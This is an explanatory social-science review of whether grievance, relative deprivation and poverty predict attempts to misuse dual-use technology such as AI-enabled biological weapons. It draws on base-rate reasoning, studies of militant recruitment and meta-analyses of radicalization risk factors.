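# Do Grievance and Deprivation Predict Attempts to Misuse Dual-Use Technology?

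## What grievance, deprivation and prediction mean here

Dual-use technology is knowledge, tools or materials that serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The methods that let a laboratory grow a virus for vaccine research would also help someone who wanted to start an epidemic, and a program that finds security holes in software is as useful to an intruder as to the software's owner. Capable AI models are also dual-use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that technology that transforms healthcare or programming could also help individuals build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. MegaSyn, a model that designs molecules, has already produced a range of toxic compounds that included the nerve agent VX, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses that episode as the basis for a scenario in which a terrorist has access to such a system.

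Nearly everyone who handles dual-use technology does so for ordinary reasons. Some researchers think hardship and a sense of injustice lead the exceptions to misuse it. Others think people who try to harm others with powerful technology are too rare and varied to predict, so only capability (what a person can do, with or without an AI model) is worth tracking. Part of this dispute is about evidence, but much of it comes from ambiguous terms. "Deprivation" can mean lacking food or resenting a pay gap, and "predict" can mean at least three things, one of which is much harder to do than the others.

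### Weapons and attempts

The most extreme misuse involves chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Many people call these "weapons of mass destruction". *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014), a University of Maryland study of who might use chemical or biological weapons, avoids that phrase because it implies a large but unspecified amount of damage. The damage is often small. For example, when jihadists in Iraq packed chlorine into vehicle bombs, the explosions burned away most of the gas. This report covers individuals and groups, not state weapons programmes.

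How far a person or group got also matters. Interest is talk, as when Osama bin Laden described acquiring such weapons as a religious duty. Pursuit means taking concrete steps to obtain a weapon, such as recruiting a chemist or trying to buy a pathogen, which is where an attempt begins in this report. Possession means having the weapon or agent, and use means releasing it against someone. Ackerman and colleagues mention more than fifty reports of al-Qaeda attempts "to obtain, produce or use" chemical and biological weapons. That figure combines several stages, and it counts reports, some of which may be wrong. Their statistical models treat seeking a weapon separately from using one, which is safer because a group's reasons for wanting a nerve agent may have little to do with whether it manages to make and release one.

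### Grievance and deprivation

A grievance is a person's belief that someone is to blame for wronging them or their group. A tenant whose ceiling leaks has a grievance if she believes the landlord let it leak to drive her out, but not if she blames no one for it.

Researchers who work from court files and news reports need a definition of grievance that they can check against those records. In *Grievance-fuelled violence*, a study for the Australian Institute of Criminology, Corner and Taylor (2023) put an offender in the grievance category if he had voiced both a sense that his own or his community's circumstances were unfair and a sense of being a victim. An offender could meet this test whether or not his complaint was justified, and whether or not he was poor.

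Absolute deprivation is a lack of income, work, schooling or other basic goods, measured without reference to how people feel about it. A family that cannot afford to heat its flat in winter is deprived in this sense, even if it does not feel deprived.

Relative deprivation is the resented sense of having less than one deserves, compared with others. In 1966 the sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished a personal form from a group form. A nurse who is angry to discover that a colleague hired in the same week earns more feels personal relative deprivation. Another nurse may be content with her own salary but resent that nurses earn less than police officers with as much training, which is the group form. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues write in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* that the personal form should be associated with things people do for themselves (working a second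 job, stealing) and the group form with collective action and hostility to other groups.

The idea of relative deprivation came from surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Men in the Army Air Corps complained more about promotion than the military police did, although the Air Corps promoted people much faster. Samuel Stouffer, who ran the surveys, reasoned that the airmen were comparing themselves with other airmen, many of whom had already been promoted. So people who are objectively better off can feel more deprived. *Relative Deprivation*, an article on income inequality and risk-taking, lists Runciman's four preconditions for the feeling: a person lacks something, knows that others have it, wants it, and thinks that getting it is realistic. Someone very poor, surrounded by people equally poor, may meet only the first and so not feel relatively deprived.

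Definitions of relative deprivation vary, and the differences matter. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes it as the gap between what one expects in life and what one gets. For Smith and colleagues, it must involve what one deserves, together with anger or resentment at not having it. People seem to distinguish between what they expect and what they deserve. When a researcher asked employees of a manufacturing company to draw up one pay plan that they expected and another that they thought just, the plans differed significantly.

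Income data alone therefore cannot measure relative deprivation, and researchers have to ask people about it. In *The haves and the have‐nots*, Lilly, Sibley and Osborne (2025) asked a panel of New Zealand adults whether they thought they earned less than other New Zealanders and whether this frustrated them, then asked the same two questions about their ethnic group. Much of the older literature skipped this step. Smith and colleagues excluded 202 studies that inferred feelings of deprivation from respondents' demographic details, and another 99 that inferred them from aggregate measures such as a country's income inequality. The second kind of inference is an ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about the places they live in. A country can be both unequal and violent even if the people who commit the violence are not the ones who feel cheated.

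### Three things "predict" can mean

A factor predicts in the population sense if the average rate of attempted misuse is higher among people who have it. It predicts in the comparison sense if it distinguishes people who attempt misuse from otherwise similar people who do not. It supports a forecast if we can tell what a particular person will do from knowing that they have it.

An invented country of ten million adults shows how much these differ. One adult in ten there is deeply resentful. This is a realistic share, since Lilly and colleagues placed 9.5% of their 75,073 New Zealanders in a "Deprived" class, with moderate personal and high group relative deprivation. The following numbers of people, which are made up, attempt a serious attack in a year.

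| | Adults | Attempts in a year | Attempts per million adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resentful | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 9,000,000 | 18 | 2 |

Resentment easily passes the population test, because resentful people attempt attacks at five times the rate of everyone else. But the chance that any one resentful person will attempt an attack this year is only 1 in 100,000. Someone who predicted an attack from each of the million resentful adults would be right ten times and wrong 999,990 times. They would also miss 18 of the 28 attackers, who come from the much larger contented group.

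The table doesn't show how the comparison test would turn out. If all 28 attackers were men under thirty, and resentful young men attempted attacks no more often than contented young men, resentment would look dangerous only because young men make up most of the resentful group and a small part of everyone else. Checking for this requires comparing resentful people with contented people of the same age and sex.

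The forecast fails because the base rate is so low. The base rate is how common something is in a population before anything else is known about a given person. Here it is 28 in ten million, or about 3 in a million, and five times that is still only 14 in a million. The invented figures are probably far too high for biological weapons. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that such attacks have historically been very rare.

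Studies report the strength of a factor in different units, and the choice of unit can make the same effect look strong or weak. Odds compare the number of times something happens with the number of times it does not, so a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and odds of one to one. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is very close to the ratio of risks, and in the invented country both are 5. The two differ more when the outcome is common. For example, risks of 90% and 45% have a ratio of 2 but an odds ratio of 11.

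Neither figure gives the size of the risk itself. *What's the Risk*, a guide to these statistics, points out that a risk of 0.2% is double a risk of 0.1%, just as 90% is double 45%, but the first difference is only a tenth of a percentage point.

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two things rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. For resentment and attacks in the invented country, *r* is only about 0.0014, even though it comes from the same table as the fivefold rate. Correlations for more common outcomes are larger. Across 210 studies, Smith and colleagues found an average correlation of +0.11 between relative deprivation and the outcomes it might affect, from poor health to protest. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that the two things have in common, which is about 1% for 0.11. In a set of excluded tests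 that used data on whole societies, the average was +0.51. Averaging over a society removes most of the differences between individuals, so correlations between averages are often high, and the +0.51 doesn't show how strong the relationship is among individuals.

### Why attackers alone are not enough

Corner and Taylor classed 103 of their 120 offenders as grievance-fuelled. That is 86%, and it is tempting to conclude that grievance predicts violence. But everyone in the sample had carried out or planned a violent act. This suits a study of how grievances develop among offenders, which is what Corner and Taylor wanted. The 86% is the share of offenders who had a grievance, whereas a forecaster needs the share of aggrieved people who offend. Bayes' theorem links the two:

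P(attempt, given grievance) = P(grievance, given attempt) × P(attempt) ÷ P(grievance)

With 86%, the invented country's base rate of 2.8 in a million, and a guess that one adult in five has some kind of grievance, the result is about 12 in a million. The 86% hardly helps prediction because the event is so rare and grievances are so common.

The remedy is to ask the same questions about a comparison group of people who did not attack. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public recruited online. Several supposed warning signs were more common among the public, including money problems, bereavement, being disrespected and feeling like a helpless victim. The terrorists more often had criminal convictions, a recent job loss, escalating anger and some experience of prejudice or injustice. A researcher who studied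 only the terrorists could have listed all of these as warning signs.

Clemmow and colleagues acknowledge most of the comparison's weaknesses. Members of the public answered for themselves, while information about the terrorists came from court records and the press. Journalists seldom report hardships such as a broken promise, so some of the public's extra misfortunes may just be better recorded. The groups also differ in sex (almost 98% of the terrorists were men, against 45% of the public), so the study is better evidence of how common a hardship is in general than of what distinguishes an attacker from a similar man who doesn't attack.

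Hardly anyone has properly tested forecasts of what individuals will do. In *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) found 20 studies, published up to the end of 2021, of the checklists that police, prisons and clinicians use. In none of them did researchers score people first and then wait to see what they did. One checklist had an average correlation of 0.62 with violence, with wide variation between studies, but the outcome was already known in all of them, so 0.62 measures how well the checklist describes past attackers.

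### From motive to harm

Motive is one link in a longer chain. Expected harm in a year can be written as a product:

expected harm = number of people able × share who try × chance of success × harm done

If grievance and deprivation make a difference, they would do so by changing the attempt rate, which is the share who try. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a formula with three terms (attempt rate, success rate and severity), while Righetti starts a step earlier, with how many people could make a dangerous virus at all. Because the terms multiply, doubling the attempt rate raises expected harm as much as doubling the chance of success.

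However, the terms may not be independent. *Dark Speculation* discusses AI analyst Holden Karnofsky's argument that very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and that AI could give the necessary skills to people who have only the desire. If so, a more capable model changes who is able to make a weapon as well as how many people are, and the newly able may not attempt it at the same rate as trained biologists.

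A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what route, and with what chance of success. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using an AI model instead of what was already available. To show the effect of uplift, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats an attack as a series of stages, each with its own probability of success given that the earlier ones succeeded. With five stages at 50% each, an attacker succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI model that made one stage certain would double that to about 6%.

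The same paper gives no values for how often anyone would attempt a biological attack. It focuses on the chance of success, which it treats as the term that AI affects most directly. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post criticized a similar emphasis in 1987, writing that plans against nuclear terrorism rested mainly on terrorists' technical capabilities and gave "insufficient weight to psychological motivations". Ackerman and colleagues, who define threat as motivation multiplied by capability, quoted Post 27 years later because they thought his criticism still held and also applied to chemical and biological weapons. They wrote that there was plenty of research on the weapons and on the vulnerability of targets, but that the characteristics and decisions of the perpetrators had received far less attention.

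## Poverty, schooling and who joins violent groups

Very few people have tried to use a chemical or biological weapon, so most of what researchers know about who commits political violence comes from armed groups that fight with guns and explosives. Much of this research began as a test of the claim, made by politicians after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that poverty drives people to terrorism. In March 2002, President George W. Bush told a United Nations conference, "We fight against poverty because hope is an answer to terror." If so, we might expect militants to be poorer and less schooled than the people around them, and poor countries to produce more militants.

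### Militants and their neighbours

*Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) examines Hezbollah, the Shiite movement that formed in Lebanon in 1982 to fight the Israeli occupation. It compares 129 members of Hezbollah's military wing who died between 1982 and 1994 with 120,796 Lebanese aged 15 to 38 from a 1996 government survey. Eli Hurvitz of Tel Aviv University had collected the fighters' biographies from Hezbollah's weekly newspaper. The fighters were slightly less likely to be poor than the survey group and somewhat more likely to have gone to secondary school.

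The poverty gap between the fighters and the population is tiny. The newspaper gave enough detail to judge the poverty of only 50 fighters, and 14 of them (28%) were poor, compared with the 16 or 17 expected if fighters were as poor as the population. The measures of poverty also differ, because Krueger and Malečková often had to guess from a father's occupation, while the government survey scored 11 living conditions. When they narrowed the comparison to Beirut and the heavily Shiite districts, a poor person's odds of being a fighter were about 40% lower than those of someone who wasn't poor. But for that calculation they gave every fighter of unknown status the average of the known ones, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Still, if the movement had recruited mainly among the poor, more than 14 of the 50 would have been poor.

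The gap is much wider among Palestinians. *Evidence about the Link Between Education, Poverty and Terrorism among Palestinians* (2007), by the economist Claude Berrebi, uses Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad documents from the late 1980s to May 2002. According to JNS (2016), a news agency that interviewed Berrebi, 16% of the 285 militants he studied were poor, about half the share among Palestinians in general. Of the 208 whose schooling he knew, 65% had some higher education, compared with 15% of Palestinians of the same age, sex and religion.

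Both studies rely on what armed groups published about their own members, and a group may prefer to write about its most accomplished dead. *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2012) avoids this problem by using Israeli security service records of all 157 Palestinians who carried out or attempted a suicide attack between September 2000 and December 2006. In these records, 20% had an academic education, a much lower share than in the other two studies but still more than double the 8% among Palestinians overall.

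| Militants | Measure | Militants | Comparison population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah dead, 1982–94 | Poor | 28% | 33% |
| Hezbollah dead, 1982–94 | Attended secondary school or beyond | 47% | 38% |
| Palestinian militants, late 1980s–2002 | Poor | 16% | 31% |
| Palestinian militants, late 1980s–2002 | Some higher education | 65% | 15% |
| Palestinian suicide attackers, 2000–06 | Academic education | 20% | 8% |

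The pattern also appears outside the Middle East's Islamist groups. Krueger and Malečková listed 27 members of the Jewish Underground, which attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s, and found teachers, engineers, a chemist and a combat pilot among them. They also cite a 1983 study by Russell and Miller of more than 350 militants from 18 groups, including the Irish Republican Army and Italy's Red Brigades, in which about two-thirds had some university training. Neither list has a proper comparison group, but two-thirds would have been a very high share in almost any country in the 1960s and 1970s, the period Russell and Miller covered.

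Opinion polls show a similar pattern in sympathy for militants. When a Palestinian research centre polled 1,357 adults in December 2001, 74% of the unemployed supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 87% of merchants, farmers and professionals and 90% of students. *Poverty and Support for Militant Politics* (Blair, Fair and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 6,000 people in Pakistan about four militant organisations. The survey measured support indirectly because many people won't answer direct questions on the subject. Support rose slightly with income. Blair and colleagues had expected the urban poor to be less sympathetic because they suffer more from militants' violence. *Relative Poverty, Perceived Violence, and Support for Militant Politics* (2016), by some of the same researchers, tried to separate the effect of being poor from that of feeling poor.

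However, these polls are weak evidence about who joins, because at least 72% of Palestinians at every level of schooling supported armed attacks, and only a tiny fraction of them ever took part in one.

The choice of comparison group matters too. Bengali independence activists who turned to violence had more schooling and better jobs than the average Bengali, but they were less educated and less wealthy than the activists who stayed peaceful. Politics of any kind tends to attract people with time and education. Comparing violent activists with the whole population may therefore mostly show what predicts political activity, and different factors could predict which activists become violent.

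### Poor countries and unfree countries

Comparing militants with their neighbours could miss an effect of poverty if well-off people in poor countries take up arms on behalf of their poorer countrymen, which Krueger and Malečková call the Robin Hood model. To test this, they identified the home countries of the attackers in major international terrorist incidents from 1997 to 2002. Allowing for population, the poorest quarter of countries produced about twice as many attacks as the richest quarter. But poor countries also tend to have fewer civil liberties, and once they accounted for that, the difference disappeared. Countries with strong civil liberties produced about a fifth as many attacks as otherwise similar countries with weak ones.

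Abadie (2004), in *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism*, extended the question to domestic as well as international terrorism. He had expected to find a link with poverty because earlier studies had found one for civil war. "When you look at the data, it's not there," he told the Harvard Gazette (2004). He did find that countries with intermediate levels of political freedom had more terrorism than either free countries or harsh dictatorships. Abadie suggested that terrorism may rise temporarily while a dictatorship is becoming a democracy, as in Spain and Russia. James Piazza looked at casualties as well as the number of attacks and, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Roots of Terrorism*, found no significant effect of poverty, unemployment or economic growth.

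These results are weaker evidence against poverty as a cause of terrorism than they look, because it isn't clear that adjusting for civil liberties is right. If poor countries just happen to be less free, the adjustment is right. But if poverty helps keep repressive governments in power, repression is one of the ways poverty causes terrorism, and adjusting for it hides part of the effect. Krueger and Malečková themselves caution that the lack of a correlation doesn't prove there is no causal link.

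National averages can also hide deprivation in part of the population. A country may have a high income per head and a minority that can't get work. Philip Verwimp compared European countries and found that more people left to fight in Syria and Iraq from those with a larger job-market gap between natives and immigrants from outside the European Union.

Long-run trends can create a misleading correlation between hardship and violence. In 1933 the sociologist Arthur Raper reported a correlation of −0.53 between cotton prices and the annual number of lynchings in the American South, which became early evidence that hardship leads to violence. But over those decades lynchings were declining while the economy was growing. When Green, Glaser and Rich removed the long-run trends from the data in 1998, the correlation disappeared. Lynchings also didn't rise during the Great Depression.

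Short-run changes in income seem to affect some kinds of violence. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Magazine's *Tactical response*, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita said that when the world price of coffee dropped in 1997, rebel attacks in Colombia rose sharply in the coffee-growing regions and stayed level elsewhere. Growing coffee employs a lot of people, so many lose wages when its price falls. Oil employs few people but is worth stealing, and when its price jumped, attacks rose in the oil regions.

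The two Palestinian uprisings, or intifadas, followed different economic trends. Between 1985 and 1988 the real daily wage of Palestinian college graduates fell by about 30%, while less-schooled workers' wages held steady or rose a little. Joshua Angrist, who studied the fall in graduates' wages, thought it might have contributed to the first uprising, which broke out in December 1987. It is hard to explain the second uprising in a similar way, because it began in September 2000, after unemployment had fallen from 49% in March 1996 to 17% in the spring of 2000.

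### Islamic State's personnel records

The best evidence that economic hardship does increase recruitment comes from the forms Islamic State used to register foreign men arriving in Syria and Iraq in 2013 and 2014. A defector gave the forms to journalists. In *Transnational Terrorist Recruitment*, Brockmeyer, Joubert and colleagues (2021) analysed those of 3,965 recruits from 61 countries, roughly 30% of the foreigners arriving in that period. About 52% of the recruits had a secondary education and another 31% a tertiary one. Recruits from most countries were better educated than the workforce at home, which fits the earlier findings about Hezbollah and Hamas.

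Because the forms recorded schooling, Brockmeyer and colleagues could make comparisons within countries. In Egypt, unemployment was higher among people with more schooling, so if unemployment pushes people towards Islamic State, highly educated men should make up an unusually large share of Egypt's recruits. In Azerbaijan, unemployment was higher among people with less schooling, so less educated men should make up an unusually large share. Both predictions held. This method removes the effect of anything that affects everyone in a country equally, such as its laws or harsh policing, and so avoids the main weakness of studies that compare whole countries.

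Across all countries, unemployment had no significant relationship with recruitment, but the relationship varied with distance from Syria and Iraq. In the nearest quarter of countries (within 1,050 miles), an extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 15% more recruits. In the farthest quarter (more than 2,500 miles away), it was associated with about 20% fewer.

Brockmeyer and colleagues think the cost of travel explains this. An unemployed man gives up less by leaving and may have more reason to resent his government, but he also has less money for the journey. Recruits commonly paid their own way, and some sold everything they owned to do so. The pattern was much the same when the researchers used air fares instead of miles. Visa-free entry to Turkey made no difference, which makes sense because a visa cost less than $100 and the average fare was $511.

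If unemployment caused the difference, the effect was large. Around 7,500 foreign recruits came from the nearby countries in those two years. Brockmeyer and colleagues calculate that about 1,200 fewer would have joined if unemployment there had been one percentage point lower.

That estimate depends on only 13 countries, though, and distance may be a proxy for something else. The researchers tested many alternatives, including national income, corruption and the Muslim share of the population, and the result for distance held in every test. They still describe their results as correlations. The unemployment figures also cover everyone in a country with a given level of schooling, so the recruits themselves may have had jobs. In that case, anger or poor prospects in a bad job market might have led men to leave even if they were not deprived.

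Other research that Brockmeyer and colleagues cite also suggests that jobs can reduce violence. Better work opportunities reduced violence among young people in Chicago, former fighters in Liberia and villagers in parts of India with a Maoist rebellion. In Iraq, however, Eli Berman and colleagues found more violence where wages were higher. They argue that better-paid communities are harder for a government to win over with money.

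### How groups choose among volunteers

Militants tend to be better off than their neighbours, yet bad job markets sometimes increase recruitment. Both can be true if armed groups turn away some applicants.

At least some violent groups turn volunteers away. Between 1996 and 1999 the aid worker Nasra Hassan interviewed nearly 250 Palestinian militants and people close to them. A Hamas leader complained to her of "the hordes of young men who beat on our doors" asking to go on suicide missions. The groups generally refused to send anyone under 18, married men with family responsibilities, and men who were their family's only earner. Rules like these may explain some of the differences between militants and other people. For example, Berrebi found that married Palestinians were much less likely to take part in attacks, which could reflect recruiters' preferences as much as those of married people.

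Bueno De Mesquita (2005), in *The Quality of Terror*, turned this idea into a mathematical model of a government, a terrorist organisation and its potential volunteers. Each potential volunteer compares what the cause is worth to them with what they could earn in an ordinary job. People with little ability or education earn less, so they are the most likely to volunteer. The organisation then picks the best volunteers.

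Suppose a town has 100 people with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Each person's wage equals their ability, and the cause is worth 60 to everyone. A person volunteers if the cause is worth more than their wage, so the 59 people with abilities below 60 volunteer. If the group needs five people, it takes the five most able volunteers, whose abilities range from 55 to 59.

If a recession cuts wages by a fifth, someone with an ability of 70 earns 56 instead of 70. That is less than the 60 the cause is worth to them, so they volunteer too. The cutoff rises to 75, because 80% of 75 is 60, and the most able volunteer now has an ability just below 75.

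| | Normal wages | Wages down by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 59 | 74 |
| Average ability of volunteers | 30 | 37.5 |
| Abilities of the five chosen | 55–59 | 70–74 |
| Average ability of the five chosen | 57 | 72 |
| Average ability in the town | 50.5 | 50.5 |

Low wages make people in this town volunteer, and the volunteers as a whole are well below average in ability and pay. But the group rejected nearly all of them, so a researcher who compared the five militants with the town would find the militants more capable and better paid than average, even before the recession. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that low wages have nothing to do with joining.

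The example also shows why the number of attacks may be a bad measure of the effect of hardship. The recession adds 15 volunteers, but if the group's leaders still want only five attackers, it changes the quality of the attackers and not the number of attacks. If the group took everyone, the number of militants would rise by a quarter, and they would be less able than the town's average.

The model depends on having more volunteers than places, and my example also assumes that everyone values the cause equally. But Krueger and Malečková suspect that educated people often care more about political causes. If so, armed groups could end up with educated members without rejecting anyone. They also think groups prefer educated recruits, so both explanations could be right. To separate the two, researchers would need data on the people the groups turned away.

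Benmelech and colleagues tested the model's main prediction, that a weak economy gives groups better attackers. For each of their 157 suicide attackers, they looked up unemployment in the attacker's home district in the three months before the attack. Their unemployment measure included people who weren't looking for a job. An extra percentage point of unemployment raised the chance that the attacker had some academic education by 1.37 points, the chance of previous involvement in terrorism by 0.81 points, and the chance of being over 20 by 0.62 points. Attackers from districts with high unemployment also struck large cities more often. But the number of suicide attacks from a district was not correlated with its unemployment rate. The model predicts all of these results if leaders decide how many attacks to launch and then choose the best people available.

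The exact figures are uncertain. Only 31 of the attackers had any academic education, and without an adjustment for differences between years, the estimate of 1.37 falls to 1.06 and is no longer statistically significant. In a smaller set of 64 attackers, for whom there were also data on Israeli curfews, it is 0.61. Higher unemployment had no consistent relationship with the number of people killed or wounded. One might have expected casualties to rise with unemployment, because Benmelech and Berrebi had earlier found that better-qualified attackers killed more people and failed less often when groups sent them against important targets. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that luck affects the outcome of an attack more than it affects the choice of attacker or target.

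### Attacks that need skill

Suppose an attack in the invented town requires an ability of at least 70. At normal wages, none of the volunteers can do it. After the recession five can, although the total number of volunteers has grown by only a quarter. Hardship could therefore matter more for difficult attacks than for easy ones. It would matter most when skilled people lose their jobs or see their pay fall, because the town's poorest residents were already willing to volunteer. A stronger attachment to the cause would have the same effect as the recession. If the value residents place on the cause rose from 60 to 75 at normal wages, the same 74 people would volunteer.

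No recruiter screens people who act alone. If the model is right about who volunteers, lone attackers should on average be less able than the members of a selective group, and most would fail at anything difficult. But if the attack became easier, so that the ability it required fell from 70 to 55, five of the original volunteers could carry it out, even if wages and beliefs stayed the same. Karnofsky's worry about AI and biological weapons is similar, because it concerns people who already have the desire and lack only the skill.

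Carrying out a suicide bombing is very different from making a biological weapon, though. A suicide bomber doesn't need to know how to build the bomb, and a university degree is a crude measure of ability because it doesn't distinguish a microbiologist from a literature student. The Palestinian data support the idea that selective groups get better-educated recruits when jobs are scarce, but they can't show whether an unemployed microbiologist is any more likely than an employed one to try to make a weapon.

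## Felt injustice and relative deprivation as predictors of violent extremism

The studies of Hezbollah, Hamas and Islamic State recorded recruits' schooling, poverty or local job markets, but not whether the recruits felt unfairly treated. A militant with a good job can still resent how others treat him or his people. If resentment drives political violence, that could explain why militants are seldom the poorest people in their neighbourhoods. Researchers have tested the link between resentment and violence mostly by surveying people who have never been violent.

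### From comparison to violence

Runciman's 1966 book on relative deprivation was about how English people felt about inequality, not about violence. The political scientist Ted Gurr turned the idea into a theory of revolt in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He defined relative deprivation as the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. Suppose miners earn $3,000 a month and think that is fair. If their pay falls to $2,000, a gap of $1,000 opens. The same gap opens if their pay stays at $3,000 but they come to believe they deserve $4,000, perhaps after learning what the mine's owners make.

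Gurr argued that a wide gap between what people believe they deserve and what they think they can get makes them angry, but that anger alone doesn't start a revolt. People must also blame the government or some other political target, and think that violence is justified and likely to work.

Psychologists later put more weight on comparisons between groups. Obaidi and Kunst (2025) argue in *The Role of Relative Deprivation in the Process of Radicalization* that the group form of relative deprivation is the one that matters, and that the missing goods can be symbolic as well as material. Imagine a woman from a linguistic minority who notices that nearly all the judges in her province come from the majority. She thinks her people deserve a fair share of these posts, gets angry that they don't have it, blames the government, and joins a group that bombs courthouses. She could have stopped at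 any point, for example by comparing her province with a poorer one across the border, deciding that the majority's candidates were better qualified, or standing for parliament. Most people do stop before violence. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever commit violence for them.

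Obaidi and Kunst think people are more likely to support violence when they believe their group can't put things right by normal means. That would fit Krueger and Malečková's finding that countries with strong civil liberties produce fewer attacks. But when Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled the available survey studies, people's sense of having political influence did not correlate significantly with support for violence (−0.05) or willingness to take part in it (0.09). Obaidi and Kunst could still be right, because their claim is about people who already have a grievance, while these correlations cover everyone.

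The theory can also explain privileged extremists. Obaidi and Kunst stress that the injustice can be imaginary, so members of a dominant group can feel deprived too. And people can feel deprived on behalf of others, as a prosperous Irish American in Boston might have done for Catholics in Belfast. Wolfowicz and colleagues suggest this could be why some well-off and educated people become terrorists.

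If relative deprivation requires neither real disadvantage nor personal hardship, someone can use it to explain almost any attack after the fact. The theory is testable only if researchers measure feelings of deprivation separately from the violence.

### The wish to matter

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues have a rival account, in which people turn to extremism in order to matter. *The significance quest theory and the 3N model* (Da Silva, Amadio and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as a need for significance, a narrative (an ideology that a person adopts), and a network of radical companions. *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism* explains how the need could lead to violence. Just as a very hungry person may steal because hunger crowds out concerns such as staying out of trouble, someone consumed by a loss of worth may stop caring about safety,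 family or the law. Even then, people turn violent only if the ideology presents violence as a way to matter, and usually only if their companions support that idea.

Kruglanski's significance quest theory covers some people whom relative deprivation theory does not. A surgeon who knows she lost her licence through her own mistakes has lost significance but has no one to resent. A young man who wants glory may have lost nothing, but Kruglanski's theory still covers him because a chance to gain significance can also set off the quest. In other cases the two theories are hard to tell apart. Kruglanski counts the humiliation of a person's group as a loss of significance, and a humiliated group usually feels deprived as well.

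Some evidence supports the theory. According to *Grassroots community actors leading the way*, Kruglanski and his colleagues found that people with extremist ideologies were more likely to pursue their ideological goals if they had failed at work, suffered rejection or been victims of abuse. In experiments that included imprisoned terrorists in Sri Lanka and the Philippines, feeling insignificant made people more uncertain and increased their need for clear-cut answers, which affected how radical they were.

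*Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024) is the broadest test, and its results are less favourable. It pooled 248 correlations from 75 samples with 30,082 participants, covering four needs: belonging, self-esteem, the respect of others, and self-actualisation, which includes finding meaning and certainty. The overall correlation between needs and extremism was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the need for respect, which is closest to Kruglanski's concept of significance, the correlation was only 0.08.

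The overall figure combines two kinds of study. Some asked whether people's needs were satisfied, and people with satisfied needs were slightly less extreme (−0.09). Others asked how strongly people desired things such as acceptance or respect, and people with strong desires were more extreme (0.21). So craving acceptance or respect seems to matter more than lacking it. Kruglanski could reply that the craving is the quest, and that a loss is only one way to start it. But then hardship may explain little of the extremism, since some people want respect more than others do, whatever has happened to them.

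These results also come almost entirely from questionnaires about beliefs and intentions. Only 2 of the 248 correlations involved behaviour.

### A hundred risk factors compared

Wolfowicz and colleagues' review can be used to compare felt injustice with other explanations. It covers 101 possible risk and protective factors, drawing on 127 studies with 206 samples from 20 wealthy democracies. It excludes studies that examined only terrorists.

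They analysed three outcomes separately: radical attitudes (supporting or excusing political violence), radical intentions (a stated willingness to take part in it), and radical behaviour (actual involvement in it, from property damage to terrorism). The table gives the average correlations for some of the factors. An asterisk marks a figure that is not significantly different from zero, and a dash means there was no estimate.

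| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | −0.04 | −0.03* | – |
| Education | −0.07 | −0.03* | −0.04* |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06* | 0.19 |
| Recent job loss | – | – | 0.37 |
| Perceived injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Personal relative deprivation | 0.11 | 0.14* | – |
| Group relative deprivation | 0.16 | 0.36 | – |
| Quest for significance | 0.14 | 0.11 | – |
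| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Deviant peers | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Previous imprisonment | – | – | 0.63 |

Felt deprivation predicts radical attitudes better than low income does. The correlation of −0.04 for socio-economic status means poorer people were very slightly more supportive of violence. It comes from 27 samples and more than 110,000 people, so a large overall effect across these countries is unlikely. *Risk factors for (violent) radicalization in juveniles* (Emmelkamp, Asscher and colleagues, 2020), a separate review of 30 studies of young people, also found only a very small effect of poverty, and somewhat larger effects of perceived discrimination, unfair treatment by authorities and threats to one's group.

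Resentment on behalf of a group also correlates more strongly with violent extremism than resentment about one's own position does. We would expect this from Smith and colleagues' distinction between the two, because people commit political violence for a group.

However, group deprivation ranks only 28th of 71 risk factors as a predictor of attitudes, about level with having deviant friends and well behind criminal history, which ranks 12th. Personal deprivation ranks 42nd and perceived injustice 50th. Enjoying risks for their own sake has a correlation of 0.31, almost twice that of group deprivation.

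Group deprivation ranks higher for intentions, at 11th of 37 predictors, but this ranking leaves out criminal history and deviant friends, for which there were no estimates. The best predictor of intentions was identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group, at 0.52. *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (2023), which pooled 90 studies, also reports a strong relationship, though its size varied a lot between studies.

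There was no estimate for relative deprivation as a predictor of behaviour. The closest factor is a sense of personal injustice, which ranks 17th of 26, based on three samples. *Risk and Protective Factors Associated with Violent Extremism* (Da Silva, Amadio and colleagues, 2024) also lists perceived injustice as a risk factor for violence, but it takes this from Wolfowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

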